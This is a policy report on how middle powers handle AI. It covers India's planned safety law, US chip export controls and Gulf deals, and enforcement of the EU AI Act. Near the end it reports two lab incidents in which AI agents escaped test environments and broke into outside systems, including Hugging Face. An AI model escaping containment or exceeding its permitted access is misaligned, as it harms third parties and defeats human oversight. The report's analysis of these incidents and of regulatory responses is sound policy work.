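
### A safety law at home

India has meanwhile become more interested in regulating AI at home, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence silenced it. In July, Krishnan said that the country might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). In October, Vaishnaw, the technology minister, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety, with deepfakes a particular concern. He also wanted industry to take the main responsibility and technical tools to do part of the work (Prokerala, 2026,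 *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*). The telecoms regulator has gone further and proposed that operators set up AI safety committees and report serious incidents.

In November, India disclosed its first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent. Goswamy's *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (2026) treats the incident as an early test of whether New Delhi and Washington can manage such risks together. On 6 December the consultation paper was still unpublished, and the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

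Rules on deepfakes or telecoms networks would fall mostly on companies operating in India, and Washington has little reason to object to them. But American companies could say that a duty on foreign developers to test their models or report failures to Indian authorities broke the February pledge on regulation. If the paper proposes such a duty, that will be better evidence of India's independence than anything India has signed so far.

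## The Gulf states and American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has accepted nearly every condition that Washington is known to have attached to AI chips, whereas India has usually put up with a supplier's refusal. By July 2026 the UAE government could import the chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia has followed the same course more slowly. Both Gulf states have capital, cheap energy and room for data centres, but neither makes advanced chips. The terms they later negotiated grew out of an American rule they had no part in writing.

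### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide rule that capped most countries' chip imports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote the rule to preserve the American lead in AI and to keep the technology from people who might use it for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

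The rule sorted countries into three groups, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists in full. Companies from 18 allies could buy chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them. BIS would normally refuse sales to Macau and 22 states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), formed the middle group, which included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members.

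Under this rule, a Saudi company could have received about 1,700 high-end chips a year without a licence. For more, the seller would have applied to BIS, which would normally have approved sales until the whole country reached its cap of about 50,000 chips, and would have refused them after that. The cap would have doubled to about 100,000 if the Saudi government had given Washington certain assurances. The company could also have become a "validated end user" by passing a long review of its security and its links to embargoed states. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), such companies would have had their own allocation, which didn't count towards the country's cap.

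An American cloud company with the same status could have built in Saudi Arabia without using up the Saudi cap. It would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, with no more than a quarter in the middle group and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. For a company with as many chips as Microsoft, 7% would be a very large site, so the easiest way for a Gulf state to get a big data centre would have been to let an American company own it.

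The controls on closed models' weights had a similar effect. Their threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations was about twice what developers had used for the most advanced models of the time. BIS would normally have refused to let a company based in the middle group, such as an Emirati one, hold weights above the threshold, though an American company could have stored them in Abu Dhabi if the site met security standards. A closed model trained in the Gulf on Nvidia chips would also have come under American export law if it crossed the threshold. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open ones.

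The European Commission objected at once that the AI diffusion rule limited sales to some EU members, and Indian officials resented India's place in the middle group. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Officials said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it burdened American companies and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The official reasons therefore included importing states' objections. But chip companies had protested too, and the new administration already wanted to discard its predecessor's AI policy, so the importers' objections probably contributed little to the decision.

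### Chip rules after the withdrawal

The withdrawal freed most of the middle group but not the Gulf states. BIS kept enforcing an older licence requirement for countries on certain American lists of concern, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both on the missile technology list. Every large chip sale to them still needed Washington's approval, which gave American officials leverage each time.

BIS had promised a replacement rule, and in February 2026 it sent one to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the framework. Officials instead changed the rules in pieces, revising the terms for selling certain chips to China in January 2026. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the United States had enough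 of the product and that the buyer had adequate security (Federal Register, 2026). Washington was thus asking Gulf states to keep American chips away from Chinese users while preparing to license some sales to China.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes four changes that matter to importing states:

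- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide significant computing to companies based in China or another embargoed state. The threshold equals about 760 of the high-end chips that BIS used to describe the 2025 caps. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- **More countries under licence.** Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand join the countries that need licences for advanced chips, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres owned by American companies are mostly exempt.
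- **Older licensing restored.** The rule formally restores the requirement for countries on the lists of concern, which still covers Saudi Arabia.
- **No category for model weights.** BIS deleted the 2025 framework's controls on closed models' weights.

The last change came five months after Washington had used a letter to one company to cut off foreigners' access to two models. With the general category gone, another such letter is probably the quickest way to do it again, and importing states have even less published law to rely on. For chips, the Gulf states had already promised Washington much of what the remote-access rule now requires of everyone. (The Netherlands and Japan run their own controls on the machines that make chips.)

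### The United Arab Emirates

On 15 May 2025, two days after the framework was withdrawn, Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It is planned to draw one gigawatt of power at first and five eventually. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it was the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will run it with American partners, including OpenAI and Oracle. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, expected 200 megawatts in 2026, about 4% of the planned five gigawatts.

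The promised chips arrived more slowly than the headlines suggested. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cited unnamed sources who said that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Six months later, BIS licensed G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 processors or their equivalent, 7% of that annual figure. Even so, this one licence probably exceeded the basic limit of 50,000 chips that the framework would have set for the entire country, because a GB300 does several times the work of the chip used to define that limit.

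In return, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It had promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In a later rule, the US government valued Emirati direct investment at "over $1 trillion", a figure that probably includes such pledges as well as money already spent.

The UAE accepted several kinds of security condition:

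- **Chinese equipment and ties.** The Biden administration had limited chip sales because of G42's links with China. In late 2023 the company said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later.
- **National rules.** The government agreed to bring its security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against chips being diverted.
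- **Control of the site.** The two governments agreed to regulate access to the campus's computing power together, reserving it for large American cloud companies and some others, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*.
- **Monitoring.** G42's licence requires it to meet security and reporting conditions, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country.

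Joint regulation gives the UAE some formal say over who uses the computing power, which is more than Britain or Japan had over access to Anthropic's models in June. Washington still has more leverage because it decides whether the next chips arrive.

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE off two lists of concern and into a group of favoured partners. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, the Emirati company G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs one, including state-owned companies that BIS has not approved. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again.

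BIS did not define what it would mean for G42 to become an American company, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. It could mean moving its headquarters, selling shares or accepting American directors. In each case, Washington is asking for influence over who owns the UAE's leading AI company, a much bigger demand than control over where its chips go. The UAE would gain a more secure supply of chips, but an American G42 would also answer more directly to American orders.

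### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* records that Humain received a licence for up to 35,000 GB300s on the same day as G42 and on the same published terms. Those terms include "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but give no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Saudi conditions were lighter than the Emirati ones. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes both licences as part of a wider American "Compute Diplomacy" that followed Trump's visit to the Gulf.

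The licences came during a visit to Washington by the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, who raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Humain and Elon Musk's xAI also announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Here too, the American company gets computing capacity abroad, the Gulf state hosts the data centre, and the United States receives investment.

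In July 2026, BIS promoted the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, whose buyers still need licences. Trump had announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally, but the UAE had started removing Chinese equipment earlier, and BIS praised its export controls as a regional model. Morgan Lewis expects Washington to use the Emirati rule as a template for other Gulf states. If so, Saudi Arabia could get the same treatment by accepting similar terms.

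Both countries also depend heavily on Nvidia. When its chief executive briefly resigned in November 2026, Hancock (2026) warned in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the upheaval could complicate the region's plans. Essaid (2026) suggested instead, in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, that turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty about American policy might give Gulf technology companies an edge. This seems optimistic while those companies still need Nvidia's chips and US government permission to buy them.

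### Data centres in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Nishtha Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March, Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. A Gulf state that hosts American data centres therefore takes on some of the risk of America's wars, as do the data centres' civilian customers.

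The war should have weakened the Gulf's case for hosting AI data centres. American officials had promoted the Abu Dhabi campus as a base for serving almost half the world's population, but concentrating that much computing within range of Iranian drones is risky. The war also left the UAE more reliant on American air defence, which Washington could withhold as well as chips.

Yet the UAE got better terms four months later. In the July rule, BIS cited the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. The rule also made it easier to send the UAE drones, satellites and military equipment. The UAE's military usefulness may therefore explain the easier chip access better than anything it did about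 AI.

The strikes may also have given the two sides more reason to maintain their partnership. American companies have expensive data centres in the Gulf that they cannot move, so their government has a commercial reason to defend the region. The UAE might reasonably see the data centres as protection, although they also make the country a more attractive target.

### What the two governments have said about AI safety

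Neither government has campaigned for strict AI rules, but both have signed most of the texts put in front of them.

| Forum | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Abstained | Abstained |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN telecoms agency's governance dialogue, 2025 | Co-chaired | No comparable role |
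| A Coruña military declaration, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed |

Washington voted for the UN resolution, so the two states' abstentions, like their absences from A Coruña, probably stemmed more from military ambitions than from dependence. In the civilian talks, both states signed every statement that Washington signed. The UAE also signed the Paris statement, which Washington did not, three months before its campus deal.

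The clearest Emirati contribution came in July 2025, two months after that deal, at the AI Governance Dialogue of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Majed Al Mesmar, head of the UAE's telecoms regulator, chaired it with France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot. In their summary, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), they call technical standards, benchmarks and audit protocols "foundational" for safe AI. They also say that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as models grow, and ask for robust risk assessments.

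This goes further than the New Delhi text. But Al Mesmar and Bouverot were summing up a discussion among delegates from about 170 countries and presented the result as their own vision, so it does not commit the UAE to anything. They also did not name a capability level at which testing should begin or a body to do it. On computing power, their first concern was access.

### Security terms and safety rules

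A supplier's security conditions, like a safety regime, open a state's computing to outside scrutiny. The UAE has accepted reporting duties, a resident American export officer and shared control over who uses its main site. Few governments would let a foreign power examine their computing so closely, and an international inspector could use much of the same information.

However, the published conditions restrict who gets the chips and place almost no limits on how they are used. An approved American company could train a model in Abu Dhabi that helps users design a biological weapon without either the company or the UAE breaking the published terms. Chinese companies, meanwhile, could not rent much computing power at the same site even to run a harmless translation service. The conditions address only the danger that a rival state gets American computing power, and would do little about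 accidents or loss of control.

The UAE's reports also go to Washington rather than to an international body, and Washington can change the terms alone. In his July 2025 order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump said he wanted other countries to adopt American AI "standards, and governance models" along with the technology. The current administration rejects binding international rules, so a state that adopts its governance models would probably move away from a safety regime for now, but could move towards one if a later president wanted it.

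The UAE's acceptance of these terms therefore suggests that importers with something to offer can get concessions from a producer state, and that they use their leverage to get chips and investment. It should not count as support for AI safety rules. Neither Gulf government has publicly asked for a safety commitment in return for its money. They may have little interest in one, or may have concluded that the current administration would not give it.

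### The nuclear precedent

The UAE has made a similar bargain before, and that one did strengthen an international regime. American law requires a formal agreement before companies can export major nuclear technology. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which can produce material for a bomb. In return it got access to American technology and the political standing to build a large nuclear programme, and it ordered four reactors from South Korea that December. The United States also promised not to give better terms to any other non-nuclear-armed state in the region, and the UAE could ask to renegotiate if it did.

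The UAE's ambassador to Washington compared the AI partnership with nuclear cooperation under "strict safeguards" in a statement on UAE Perspectives. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the AI deal a "Gold Standard", the phrase non-proliferation experts have long used for the terms of the 2009 US-UAE nuclear agreement.

The nuclear terms were much stricter, though. In 2009 the UAE gave up the dangerous activity itself in a binding agreement, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that it complied. The closest equivalent in AI would be a promise not to host training of models above some capability level unless an independent body had tested them.

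Saudi Arabia refused American terms for nuclear cooperation for years because it wanted to keep the right to enrich its own uranium. In 2018, Mohammed bin Salman said the kingdom would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. When the United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement, they did not publish a Saudi promise to give up enrichment. That same week, Saudi Arabia accepted security conditions on American chips without visible dispute.

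Saudi Arabia probably bargained less hard over chips than over reactors partly because of what Washington was asking for. Keeping chips from Chinese customers costs a country some business, while giving up enrichment closes off a possible route to a weapon that its neighbour might acquire. Saudi Arabia also had better alternatives for reactors, which Russia, China, France and South Korea all sell, than for AI chips. If a second chip supplier could fill large orders, Saudi Arabia would probably bargain harder over chips, and Washington would find it more difficult to attach any conditions, including ones about safety.

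## The European Union

The European Union imports most of its frontier AI, as the Gulf states do, but it has gone further than any other importer in imposing binding safety duties on vendors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Britain, India, Japan and the UAE. Outside the EU, none of them legally obliges a developer to evaluate its models. The EU is therefore the best test of whether a large customer can set safety conditions for foreign vendors and maintain them under pressure.

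### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates most systems by their use. For instance, software that screens job applicants counts as "high-risk", so both the company that sells it and the employer that uses it have duties under the Act. Lawmakers wrote separate rules for general-purpose models because one model may end up inside thousands of products. Those rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

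Every such developer must document its model for regulators and for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models too, and under its guidance a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

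Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building a model of this kind, and must assess and reduce the dangers it poses. These dangers include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older models must comply by August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

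The Act states these duties broadly, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that spells out how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties bind companies either way. Signing gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that it should also bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

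The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025)). None of the big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list, although European companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models.

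In the first year of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the Commission could only ask developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers as a fallback for when technical talks with a developer fall short. The office is small for the job, with about 40 of its 140 staff assigned to AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, though a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

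### When a big customer has power

Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor makes a profit of €2 billion a year in Europe, and that the EU requires it to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. Testing the one model it sells worldwide would cost €200 million. Training and maintaining a separate model for Europe, and leaving the other untested, would cost €1 billion. The vendor will therefore test its worldwide model, and its customers in Brazil will get a tested model too.

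Suppose that the EU also requires a detailed confidential report on each model. Writing one for Brussels costs €10 million, but giving it to every government would expose trade secrets worth €100 million, so the vendor will write the report for Brussels alone. It complies with both requirements because its European profit is far larger than the cost. If the cost exceeded €2 billion, it would leave the European market.

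Scarce computing power would weaken the EU's position, as it would Portugal's. The vendor's government can also side with the vendor, for instance by threatening tariffs, and the EU then has to weigh the rule against the possible loss of exports.

Dependence also makes the Commission's threat to withdraw a model less credible. A withdrawal order would affect European users in roughly the same way as the US Commerce Department's letter did in June. A hospital network that has built its records system on the model would lose it, this time because of its own regulator. The Commission can therefore threaten withdrawal more credibly when good substitutes exist. Fines do not have this drawback, since the vendor pays and its customers keep the model, so the Commission will probably use them first.

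### Can a developer comply in Europe alone?

Privacy law gave Europeans high hopes for the AI Act. Many multinational companies found it simpler to apply the EU's data protection rules everywhere than to run a different system in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Joel Christoph doubts that AI will follow the same pattern. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a hypothetical compliance team at a frontier laboratory preparing its first safety report under the Code. The team must explain how it evaluated the model, how outsiders tried to make it misbehave, and how it would report incidents. It can write the report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere could also use.

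To satisfy the EU's data protection rules, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and they did not want to maintain a second, weaker set. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, so writing those documents for Europe alone is the cheaper option. Schwab and colleagues contrast this argument with that of Iradukunda (2025), who points out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Adapting a model for each market would be expensive, so on this view the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for every company that signs it.

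The Code supports Iradukunda on the main point. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a signatory's safety framework should cover all the models it is developing, selling or using. A laboratory cannot test or secure only the European part of a model. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model. The two writers therefore disagree mostly about how much of the Act's burden is testing and how much is paperwork.

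Rules about what a model refuses to do can still apply only in Europe, because many safeguards are separate filters that a developer could set more strictly there. One example is the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5.

It is harder to tell how much the rules have changed what companies do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code's safety measures with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies and collected passages describing similar practices. If a company was already following the practices in the Code, signing it changed little at first. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code will nonetheless push companies towards safer practices. Leicht considers the safety chapter the best part of the EU's effort but is unsure that it adds much beyond California's law.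 The Code may mainly make it harder for companies to drop practices they adopted voluntarily, but this effect would be visible only if a company tried to drop one.

Other governments have not copied the law itself. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, only 22% are in binding law, although Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding duties for developers. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, suggests a more modest view of the Act, as one approach among several that governments can learn from. If the EU's rules do reach other importing states, it will be mostly because vendors sell those states the same models they sell in the EU.

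### American pressure and the delayed high-risk rules

The first test came in the summer of 2025, when American technology groups and some European companies wanted the Commission to hold back the Code. Verdict reported that the chief executives of Airbus and BNP Paribas urged Brussels to pause, saying that unclear rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission published the Code in July, about two months late, and confirmed it on 1 August as an accepted way to comply. It did so even though it had good reason to avoid another quarrel with the United States. Five days before the confirmation, the two sides had announced a trade deal that set a 15% American tariff on most European goods. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code.

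The EU did give way on a different part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Makers of machinery that contains AI need only follow machinery safety rules. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready.

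Concern for domestic industry explains the Omnibus better than fear of losing access. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI and that his political group in the European Parliament pressed for the cuts. The Social Democrats in the German parliament objected that the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones. The European Parliament approved the law four days after the June order, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, but the argument over it had begun months earlier.

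The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models and their enforcement date unchanged, whereas a government that feared for its access to foreign models would relax the rules that trouble frontier developers. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole authority over most systems that a developer builds on its own model and can carry out on-site inspections (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The Omnibus also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

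The EU's choices fit Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's grid fairly well. Rules for frontier models fall mostly on American companies, because few European ones train such models, so strictness costs the EU little. The high-risk rules fall on European manufacturers, banks and employers, who asked for relief and got a delay. Airbus and BNP Paribas are a partial exception, since companies that build on frontier models can also dislike the rules for those models. American companies also wanted the delay and may have helped bring it about.

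### The June order

When Washington cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the EU institutions objected but made no threats. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that models with strong cyber abilities raised serious concerns, but said that measures to address them should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk (Newman (2026), *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

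Parliament was blunter. In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), the liberal group Renew Europe condemned the decision and asked for faster investment in European computing and research. The 27 heads of government said nothing about it when they met on 18 and 19 June. Their 22 pages of conclusions (European Council, 2026) cover subjects from Ukraine to the drugs trade and include a general wish to reduce dependencies, but don't mention AI or the order. The leaders may not have wanted to provoke Trump, but officials draft these texts weeks ahead, and the war in Ukraine left little room for other subjects.

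Anthropic left the EU institutions out when it first released Mythos to selected organisations, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026), published in May. It then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the order blocked that as well. To regain access, the Commission held talks with the White House as well as Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). There is no sign that it offered to go easier on American developers in return or threatened to be harder on them.

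The Commission could have had little success with such a threat in June, since its enforcement powers were still seven weeks from taking effect. The AI Act is also the wrong instrument because it lets the Commission keep an unsafe model out of Europe but not force a company or a foreign government to supply a safe one.

In July the Commission tried to connect the two problems in an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that powerful models must be safe and that Europeans must be able to use them. The plan promises a "blueprint" for deciding which European organisations get access to models with strong cyber abilities, and on what terms. It also promises a secure platform for trying out such models in hospitals, banks and power companies by the end of 2026. If vendors adopt the blueprint, the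 EU will have some say over who counts as a trusted user in Europe, which is more than Britain, Japan or India obtained after the order. But Washington could still overrule a vendor that followed the blueprint.

A hearing in Parliament on 14 July made the EU look less influential. The internal market committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe" (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). The episode proves little about the company's priorities, because a parliamentary committee cannot compel a foreign company to attend. Companies respond differently to the AI Office, which has been able to compel answers since August.

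### Legislation for technological sovereignty

The order added pressure to pass the laws proposed in the technology sovereignty package, which the Commission had published only about ten days earlier to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. Virkkunen used the cut-off to urge their quick adoption, according to China Daily (2026). However, DigiconAsia expects Parliament and the member states to need 18 to 24 months, which would put the final laws between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

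Fear of losing access is a better explanation here than it was for the Omnibus. The Commission was worried about dependence before June, and the order showed that the worry was reasonable. But European cloud and AI companies would also gain from any rule that steers public money away from Amazon or Google, while European companies that already rely on those services would pay for the change. Industry therefore lobbies on both sides, and the final laws will probably show which side was stronger.

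European specialists are also divided over whether sovereignty is the right goal. Some want a huge joint investment in European models, while others think Europe cannot catch up and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Politicians found the first idea easier to promote. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted that after the order, figures as far apart as Gabriel Attal of Macron's party and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for sovereignty. Virkkunen told Europeans that building frontier models would be costly, but less so than not building them. She added that public money could not cover the cost, so the plan depends on private investors who have so far mostly funded American laboratories.

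None of this would make AI safer by itself. A European frontier developer would reduce the EU's fear of being cut off, which would make it easier to enforce strict rules on American companies. But it would also give the EU an industry of its own to protect. Judging by how the EU has treated high-risk systems, it might then become less keen on strict rules for frontier models.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

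The AI Office began enforcing the model rules within weeks of receiving its powers. By 26 August 2026, the Commission had sent information requests on cybersecurity, safety and copyright to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

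The most serious cases are two incidents from the summer. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. During Anthropic's tests, a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape. On 9 October the office's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

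It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because lawmakers exempted research and both agents escaped during tests, before anyone had put them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the central question. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly. The exemption makes much less sense for an experiment that breaks into someone else's computers than for a university experiment that stays in the laboratory, and a court might well agree, but companies contesting a fine have a serious argument.

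By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings might begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The incidents themselves are the most likely reason the Commission has gone this far. Loss of control had been a phrase in the Code, and then it happened to named organisations. Fear of losing access does not explain the Commission's actions, since it would be strange for a Commission afraid of being cut off to investigate the two companies on which European cyber-defenders most depend. Lobbying by European industry does not explain them either. Industry has little reason to ask for an investigation, and it has little reason to oppose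 one that might end in a fine, because a fine would not remove the models.

Fear may still explain the slow pace, but so would a doubtful legal case. The two explanations would imply different outcomes if the Commission opened proceedings, found a breach, and then had to decide on a remedy. Leicht predicts that the Commission will back down at about that point. The EU has so far kept its rules for frontier models through a trade dispute and a cut-off, which supports Drezner and Bradford. But it has not yet made any developer do something burdensome, so Leicht's prediction has not been tested.

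### Europe's factories and their data

A separate debate is about Europe's commercial leverage rather than its regulatory power. Leicht has argued for a division of labour in which American companies build the models and Europe supplies the factories, where much of the value of AI would appear. Europe has machine makers, chemical plants and drug companies, with decades of data on how they work. American labs need such places to make their models useful in industry, so European companies could ask for secure access to the models and a share of the profits. Leicht also thinks that middle powers can influence AI development only if they are economically strong, so in principle this arrangement would eventually help Europe influence safety too.

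The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this bargain would make Europe more dependent. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that a model would have to read almost everything in a company to be useful there, including trade secrets, contracts, prices and internal correspondence, and would usually do so on an American company's computers. Supporters of the bargain promise that the data would stay in a local installation, but Caffarra sees no reason to believe this.

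The objection is mainly about bargaining power. The gains from a partnership go mostly to the side with better alternatives, and a factory that has built its processes around one model has no alternatives. A contract signed at the start will not protect it, because circumstances change and long contracts are hard to enforce. Caffarra cites online platforms as a precedent. European businesses assumed that app stores would treat them fairly because app stores need apps, but the two app stores had two million apps to choose from.

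This is a real problem, which economists call hold-up, and the locked-in importer in the invented bargain faced it too. A factory has the most leverage before it installs a model and loses some with each process it rebuilds around that model. If European companies take Leicht's advice, they should settle the terms before installing anything and avoid exclusive deals.

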